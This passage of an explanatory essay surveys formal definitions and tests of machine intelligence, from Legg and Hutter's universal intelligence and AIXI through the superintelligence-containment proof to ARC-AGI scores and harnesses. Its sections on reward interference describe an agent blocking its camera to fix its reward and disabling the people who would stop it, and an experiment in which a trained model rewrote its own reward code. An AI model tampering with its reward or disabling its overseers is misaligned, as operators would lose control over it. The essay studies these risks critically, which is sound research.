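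To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, and the agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum

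Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

over all the environments.

Because of the weights, an agent does best by acting on simple hypotheses, even though this sometimes goes wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty banknotes, one at a time, and hands over each one if the player says yes. The questioner secretly plans to shoot any player who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player says yes and dies, while a dim one may say no and survive by luck. But a game with this trap takes a longer program to describe than a game without it, so it has less weight, and the player who says yes scores higher overall.

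Legg and Hutter showed that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that learns which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random, and an agent that also remembers earlier rounds scores higher still. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. If the shortest program for simulating chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to Deep Blue's score.

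This low weight is a problem for using Υ to define superintelligence. Running a hospital or breaking into a bank is also a complex task, so a large difference in skill at it would hardly affect Υ directly. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do reasonably well in many complex environments too. That is plausible for an agent that learns, but the formula doesn't guarantee it for any particular task that worries people. Legg and Hutter also found it hard to say how a person would score, and suggested that some learning programs might not score much lower, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A superintelligence could be defined as a system with a much higher Υ than the best human, but nobody knows what the best human's Υ is.

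### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible Υ, which he called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weighting each by 2^(−K) and by how well it fits the history so far. It calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from Hutter's work on AIXI, which is why AIXI maximizes it.

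Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute K. To find the shortest program that prints a given string, we could run every program in order of length, but we would need to know whether the ones still running would ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it for every program. As more programs finish, we can lower our estimate of K, but in general we can't know that we have reached the true value. Even if we could compute K, the planning would be infeasible. An agent with four possible actions and three possible responses to each would have 12⁵⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, futures to consider over 50 rounds.

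The measure has the same difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only asymptotically computable, which means that a computer can approach the right value but there is no way to confirm that it has reached it. A practical test has to sample environments and replace K with something easier to compute. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time. People or machines taking the test continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (complexity 9, answer m). Legg and Hutter considered it the only formal definition of intelligence that had yet produced a usable test, but complained that it has no environment for the test-taker to act on.

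They defended their definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence, which is one with no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check for every pattern, but if mathematicians defined "random" as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A definition can therefore be exact and useful even though no procedure settles every case. Universal intelligence is one such definition, and it counts against the view that people need a way to measure superintelligence before they can define it.

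### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter define K with a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and the choice of machine can change how agents rank. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in environment X and 0.2 in environment Y, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, X has a complexity of 3 bits and Y of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A has the higher weighted total across the two environments. On another machine the complexities are swapped, and B has the higher total.

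| | V in X | V in Y | Sum with K(X) = 3, K(Y) = 5 | Sum with K(X) = 5, K(Y) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.119 |

A is more than twice as intelligent as B on one machine and less than half as intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

Υ depends on 2^(−K), so if switching from one universal machine to another changes K by 20 bits, a weight can change by a factor of about a million. Mathematicians usually regard the choice of machine as harmless because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program. If the translators are at most c bits long, K can't change by more than c bits for anything, and a few bits hardly matter for very long strings.

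Someone who wanted Deep Blue to do well could design a machine on which the one-digit program 0 sets up a game of chess, while a 1 followed by any other program runs that program as usual. This machine would still be universal, but chess would have a weight of 1/2 and everything else would have half its old weight. If Deep Blue earned the full reward at chess, it would score at least 0.5, more than any agent that always lost at chess could score, however good it was at everything else.

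In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is almost no limit to this kind of rigging. They used a discounted version of the measure, in which scores lie between 0 and 1. For any AIXI and any small number ε, such as 0.001, there is a reference machine on which that AIXI scores at most ε although some other agent scores at least 1 − ε. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

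The proof for AIXI is short. We imagine an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 for ever, then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter had also co-written the 2007 paper, which listed objectivity among the measure's advantages. In that paper, he and Legg acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

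The choice of machine also affects how AIXI behaves, since AIXI uses the weights as its initial beliefs. Suppose most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. As long as AIXI expects more than a minimum reward from the routine, it will follow it, and so it will never find out that departing from it would not end the rewards. If it earns rewards by predicting a string of zeros and ones, for example, it might stick to a routine that gets one digit in three right, although guessing at random would get half right.

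A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when the task is to predict a computable sequence. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever it forecast today, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore more. However, Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An operator may well prefer an agent that never learns what those actions would do.

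A system can dominate people on a list of tasks, however the tasks are weighted, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in some environment, there is always a different environment that penalizes the first agent's choice and rewards the second's at a point where the two differ. A superintelligence could therefore surpass people on every task only if the list of tasks is restricted. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" is vague, but some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

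Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and a defender of universal intelligence can reasonably ask for a natural one. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify one. The physicist Markus Müller tried using how easily machines can imitate each other, but the calculation has no solution. We could also allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. This rule wouldn't exclude every bad machine either, since the translators for a machine that favours doing nothing can be fairly short. A more modest approach would be to rank real systems using several ordinary programming languages and trust only the comparisons that come out the same in every language.

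### Objections to the weights, and a definition based on prediction

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. The two economists, who study decisions under uncertainty, welcome judging intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments. But they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They point out that people mean very different things by "simple" and that the universe contains both elementary particles and galaxies. Machine learning theory does offer a justification of Occam's razor, but it concerns how well people can learn from limited data and does not assume that the truth is simple.

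Legg and Hutter can partly reply that only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so very long programs must together get very little weight if the total is to be finite. This doesn't justify halving the weight with every added bit, or any particular ordering of the first few million environments, which largely determine the score. Dominitz and Manski's objection is also stronger against AIXI than against the measure, because AIXI acts on the weights as beliefs, whereas a definition can use any weights that suit its purpose. But a defender of the measure would then have to explain what purpose is served by giving the simplest environments the most weight.

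Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A sensible decision-maker rules out any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Usually several actions remain, and the theory doesn't single out one as best. More data may not help. A doctor who gives a patient treatment A never sees what treatment B would have done for that patient, however many others the doctor treats. Similarly, when AIXI obeys an empty threat, it never sees what would have happened if it had disobeyed. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will outperform people at problems like this, so a system could be far better than us at proving theorems and still have no better way to choose between assumptions that no data can test.

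In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses Carnap's criteria to compare six ways of defining intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, optimising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently (Chollet's approach) and predicting. Chen prefers prediction, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. The paper's "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. A weather model that forecasts rain perfectly would have only the first ability, because it doesn't use its forecasts as a farmer might to decide when to harvest hay.

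This definition is closer to the everyday concept than Υ is, and it may be easier to test on people and machines. But a forecaster can predict rain well and share prices badly, and different people benefit from different things. Producing a single ranking therefore again requires choosing how to weight different predictions and benefits.

### The containment proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a much simpler definition. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that has a program R, receives an input D describing the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the program's output. The program must also be able to imitate a universal Turing machine, which means it can run any other program. The machine is containable if there is a strategy that stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm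 people, and lets it act otherwise.

They then argue that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will cause harm. The argument turns this into the halting problem:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always finishes and always correctly answers whether a program R with input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, goes on to harm people.
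3. The new program harms people if T stops, and only then.
4. By giving the new program to the checker, we could find out whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

Turing's own proof uses a similar trick. If we had a perfect halting checker, we could write a program that uses it to predict whether a given program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, our program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so a perfect checker can't exist.

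A program could, for example, search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the valves of a chemical plant if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the 18th century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A perfect checker would have to settle this question to determine whether the program is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is incomputable. They infer from a related theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, that no procedure can detect superintelligence in every program, so we might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. The Max Planck Society titled its press release about the paper *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much broader conclusion.

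### All programs and one program

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works for all programs. This is the main criticism in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

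The busy beaver problem, which the paper uses as an example, shows that people can settle many individual cases of an undecidable problem, but that some cases remain unsolved even for very small programs. The problem is to work out how much the simplest Turing machines can do before they stop, and no procedure can solve it for machines of every size. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted in an early version of the paper that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, using many different methods for different machines. Its members proved, with a computer checking the whole proof, that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Whether some six-state machines stop depends on mathematical questions that nobody knows how to answer.

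The definition of containment also requires the strategy to let the machine act whenever it is harmless. Without this requirement, a checker could approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety. It would refuse the program that controls the valves, along with many harmless programs. In the extreme case it would refuse everything, and the machine would be useless. The theorem does not determine how many useful programs a good checker could approve. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods, which they think would always have some error rate, however small.

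The proof doesn't apply to every machine that people might call superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, because it would have to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER's researchers reply that these problems aren't arbitrary, and that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Leike and Hutter support this reply by showing that a computer can get a Υ score as close to AIXI's as we like by looking up AIXI's first moves in a finite table and repeating a single action after that. The table would be impossibly large, but a computer limited to it couldn't run other programs, and an inspector could in principle read every entry and check whether any led to a forbidden action. So even an almost perfect Υ doesn't imply the ability to run arbitrary programs, which the proof requires.

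The definition also covers machines that aren't intelligent. A home computer connected to a printer can run any program, within the limits of its memory, and act on the world. A person with a pencil and paper can do the same, as Turing observed and the paper repeats. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Presumably nobody can, but prisons, passwords and bank limits still restrain people fairly well. The theorem already applies to ordinary software, which people use every day without a perfect checker, although Alfonseca also said it would be "just a theoretical exercise" if human-level AI never arrived.

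Operators can also contain a program without predicting everything it will do. In the proof, harming people is a single, clearly marked operation. An operator who knew which operation that was could disconnect it without needing to know whether the program would ever reach it. They could also limit each run to an hour, which would avoid the halting problem because every run would have to stop. Real harms are not clearly marked, and an hour may be long enough to do a great deal of damage. But these are problems of recognising harm and limiting access, which computability theory does little to address.

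### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered what a very capable agent would do if people used rewards to give it goals. In their main example, a box measures how well things are going in the world and shows this on a screen as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but the agent's experience also fits the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent could test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. It would receive a reward of 1, because the camera determines the reward, and would then have a reason to keep the card there.

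The argument depends on several assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. The agent can come up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other cheaply.
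5. It has such a wide range of actions that it can probably achieve anything that we have no theoretical reason to think impossible.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would put the card in front of the camera, and the other two imply that this would be dangerous. The designers would want to take the card away, and the agent would get more reward if they couldn't. If it expected an average reward of 0.99 from leaving them alone and 0.999 from disabling them, even that small gain would give it a reason to disable them. It could go on using energy and materials to make its reward slightly more secure. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that humans would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

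This argument concerns what is likely, and each assumption is open to dispute. Designers might build in the bias that the third assumption rules out, although nobody knows how to do this reliably. The fifth assumption is false for an agent that can only choose chess moves, and it becomes more plausible when people connect an agent to the internet. So even someone who accepts the first four assumptions has a reason to restrict what the agent can reach. Cohen and colleagues also discuss other remedies, including agents that optimize only for the near future and agents that imitate people, and their concerns about each.

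Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reached a more hopeful result in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They designed an idealised agent that learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor and consults the mentor less and less often. Under one formal assumption, which they also tested empirically, the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world won't affect its rewards, so it has no incentive to interfere. Designers must first make this true, for example by ending the agent's task as soon as anyone opens the door of the operator's room. Nobody could run this agent either, but the result shows that high intelligence, as these theories define it, does not by itself lead to a desire for power.

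### Applying the results to trained networks

Because the definitions were exact, researchers could find the weak points in these arguments. Leike and Hutter could prove that the choice of reference machine mattered, and CSER's researchers could point to the assumption that a superintelligence must run any program. A vague claim that such a machine was "uncontrollable" would be much harder to refute. But the definitions don't describe a single concept. AIXI is the ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's measure, a home computer almost meets Alfonseca's definition, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument requires only an agent with certain abilities. Neither the containment proof nor the argument about rewards uses a value of Υ.

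None of the results carries over to trained neural networks without further work. A typical language model does a fixed number of calculations for each token, and its operator can limit the number of tokens, so the halting problem is not the main obstacle to checking it. A model that can write and run programs raises the problem again, but the operator can withhold that ability or set a time limit. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that computers can prove some properties of small networks. They checked networks with 300 units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, against precise rules about what to advise in particular situations. The main obstacles to doing the same for large language models are that they are vastly bigger and that nobody knows how to write "harms no one" as a precise rule about a network's outputs.

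Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument faces a different difficulty. AIXI chooses its actions by calculating future rewards. In training a network, reward usually serves to adjust the weights, and the finished network doesn't necessarily aim to get more of it. Cohen discussed this objection in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A network rewarded for tidying rooms might end up trying to tidy rooms, trying to please its overseers, or following habits that don't amount to a goal. Language models also learn first by predicting human text, which is closer to imitation than to AIXI's planning.

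There is some experimental evidence that reward tampering can occur anyway. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn rewards dishonestly, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In well under 1% of trials it rewrote the code to raise its score, although they had never trained it to do that. The result shows that a trained network can interfere with its reward without being anything like AIXI. It doesn't confirm the argument about advanced agents, because the experiment was artificial and the model had no power to resist its operators.

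## ARC-AGI and the measurement of intelligence without a theory

In 2019 François Chollet proposed a formal definition of intelligence quite different from Legg and Hutter's and designed a test based on it. The test, originally named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that most people find fairly easy. AI systems' scores on the current version, the third, rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, or to 99.9% with different software around the model. Researchers still have no theory of intelligence, so they disagree about what the scores mean.

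### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. A chess computer's skill may instead come from rules that programmers wrote, or from millions of practice games. With enough of either, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with a program that may be useless for everything else.

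Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The measure takes into account what a system knew at the start (its priors), how much relevant information it got from practice (its experience), and how far the real task differs from the practice (the generalisation difficulty). Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

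and the system's intelligence is a weighted average over many tasks. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the lengths of programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. A learner that starts with 200 of the relevant bits has priors of 0.2, and if practice supplies another 800, its experience is 0.8. Suppose also that someone who had the original learner and the simplest program that was perfect in practice would still need 400 bits to write the full solution. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.4. If we count the skill as 1, the task contributes 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. A slower learner that had to meet much of the information several times might have an experience of 1.8, and would get only 0.4/2, or 0.2.

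The weights depend on which skills people value. Chollet accepts this and rejects the single scale for all possible agents that universal intelligence was meant to provide. He thinks intelligence can only be compared within a shared range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can assess for now. People are specialists too. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

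*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises the objection that the everyday notion of intelligence is broader than learning efficiency, though efficient learning is surely one sign of it. A seventy-year-old judge may learn a new card game more slowly than a teenager, but most people would still call the judge intelligent. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. This is close to Carnap's view of what a definition is for.

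### The puzzles

Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula uses program lengths that nobody can compute, so ARC is designed to hold priors and experience roughly equal across test-takers. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains a red obstacle and part of a diagonal line, and in the second grid the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

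The puzzles contain no words or pictures of familiar things. Chollet designed them to need only what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, roughly what infants seem to know without being taught. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that some objects pursue goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

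ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 30 in the original. The third version replaced the puzzles with games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few possible moves, but gets no instructions and has to work out the aim of the game. A system's score on a level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for as long as its operator is willing to pay.

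### From under 1% to 99.9%

| Version | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026, verified by ARC Prize) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, the best at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026) |

Progress on the third version was slow at first. The commentator Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% about three months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

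Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry into the next turn only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the earlier parts of a long game.

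The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol got that score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

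OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% overall with those settings. Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair.

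That distinction matters because a special harness can contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. Their harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. OpenAI's settings helped across the secret games and contain no advice about how to play them, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence of ability than the Duke result. It is still a score for the model and its memory system together, which is reasonable to measure because anyone who uses Astra can use both.

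OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and they are much simpler than most of what people learn to do.

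However, Astra was more efficient than people by the benchmark's own measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But it was more expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. A ranking by moves can therefore differ from a ranking by cost, and Chollet's definition doesn't settle which kind of efficiency to prefer, although he chose to concentrate on information.

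### Whether the test measures intelligence

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it claims to measure. The construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, so researchers look for indirect evidence. People who do well on the test should also do well on other tests of the same quality and in activities that seem to need it, and irrelevant things such as practice with the format should have little effect on their scores.

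Evidence from one population may not hold for another. A vocabulary test indicates general ability fairly well in people who grew up with the same language, because they learned most of their words by working out meanings from context. A computer with a dictionary would get full marks whether or not it could work anything out. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of established validity among ARC's weaknesses. He speculated that a system able to solve the puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but added that this might prove completely wrong.

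There is some evidence that ARC measured something real. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 and improved on most benchmarks, but they did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize points out that such models soon became useful for programming, which suggests the test had detected an important change. The later systems also did some of what a person would do in an unfamiliar game. The games came with no instructions, so Astra had to work out the rules by playing. It wrote a compact notation for the objects, the controls and the rules it had inferred, and used it to plan several moves ahead.

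But ARC Prize itself believes that developers overfitted their models to the first two versions, whether or not they meant to. A developer can use a model to generate puzzles in the ARC style, check the answers by computer and train on millions of them, until hardly anything in the real test is new. ARC's data files represent each colour as a number from 0 to 9. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions did not mention ARC or explain the numbers, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, evidently because it had seen a good deal of ARC data.

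The scores on successive versions may also reflect something narrower than a general ability to learn new things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on the first two versions but 7.8% on the third, a surprisingly large drop if the earlier tests measured that general ability, though the harness explains some of it. A similar doubt applies to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize attributed its gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this looks like training on games of a particular kind, although Witness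 can't show what Anthropic did.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general criticism that Chollet's approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may only measure aptitude for that class. A system can become better at reasoning and also especially good at the kind of puzzle its developers care about, and ARC scores don't show how much each contributed to the result. Low scores were easier to interpret: when every leading model scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could finish, the models clearly lacked something, even if part of it was a way to remember earlier turns.

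### How people measured temperature before they understood heat

People can sometimes measure a quantity before they have a theory of it. By about 1600 Galileo and others had instruments that showed when something got hotter, and by 1742 Daniel Fahrenheit and Anders Celsius had proposed their scales. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not base a scale on the theory of heat engines until 1848. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how people measured temperature without a theory of it.

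The first people to measure temperature faced a circular problem. They inferred the temperature from the length of a column of mercury, assuming that mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this assumption, they had to compare the length with the true temperature, which they could know only from a thermometer they already trusted.

People first judged temperature by sensation, which was good enough to tell ice from boiling water. An instrument that agreed with sensation in clear cases could then correct it in others. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but its thermometer reading is the same. Experimenters also needed fixed points that anyone could reproduce. They found that the temperature of boiling water varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel, so they corrected for the pressure and placed the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

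In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat. He reasoned that a body has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of a good type should agree with each other even if their makers vary the details. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

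Tests of intelligence have a comparable starting point, because people agree about many clear cases. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be a fixed point, but it has already moved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. In the revised paper, it is roughly the median player among those who finished the level. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Opus 4.6 by 0.37% to 0.25% on the original list, but Opus led by 0.50% to 0.40% on the revised one. These differences are tiny, and a fixed point can survive some adjustment, as the boiling point of water did. ARC Prize's decision to report both harnesses is rather like recording the air pressure when measuring a boiling point.

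Agreement between instruments, like Regnault's, is harder to find. The nearest equivalent is the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI systems. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single combined score accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% for people. The five benchmarks may be measuring one quantity, but the scores would rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other, because the models came out over several years and later ones tended to be better at everything and to have learned from much the same text.

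The agreement also weakened on a set of four benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after developers began releasing models specialised for reasoning. The last group contained only four models, as Krakauer stresses, so the fall is suggestive at best. Even a strong common factor would only summarise the scores, and would not show that a single thing within the systems causes them.

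Intelligence differs from temperature in two further ways. First, publishing a temperature scale doesn't change the point at which water boils, but developers can train a system to do well on any test they know about. Second, when two bodies are each in thermal balance with a third, no heat flows between them if they touch, whatever they are made of. This regularity is why a single number works for baths, stars and frying pans, and nobody has found a similar one in minds. The history of the thermometer shows that people can measure a quantity before they have a theory of it, but it doesn't show that intelligence is one quantity. Intelligence may be more like the weather, which meteorologists describe with separate figures for temperature, pressure, humidity and wind.

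### Measuring first

Hernandez-Orallo (2017), the computer scientist who designed the C-Test, wrote in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* that "we cannot go too far about the perils of superintelligence" without an effective way to measure intelligence, because we need to know how technology can extend intelligence beyond the kinds we are familiar with. He added that the animal kingdom offers no gold standard, and that the meaning of "human-level" is becoming less clear as people rely on machines in different ways.

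His argument is strong against anyone who forecasts when a superintelligence will arrive, but weaker against questions about control. His own current worries include a system that disables its off switch and one that takes an instruction too literally, and engineers can test for both without ranking the system's intelligence. He even suspected that the more immediate danger came from autonomous machines not intelligent enough to foresee what they were doing.

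Hendrycks, Song and a large group of colleagues have since tried to base a measure on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistics on how people's test scores correlate.

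| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each test describes a task and gives examples. The tasks include summarising the end of a story the system read the day before, repeating a rhythm, and finding the way through a maze. People assess the system by hand with the best tests they can find. This makes it harder for a developer to train for a fixed set of questions, but two examiners may well give different total scores.

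Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but could not store new memories would be like a person with amnesia. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a simple average, because strengths can then make up for a serious weakness. Averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result makes low scores count for more, and would give GPT-5 about 49%. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total to zero. The critics average over a range of such methods and get about 24% from the same ten scores.

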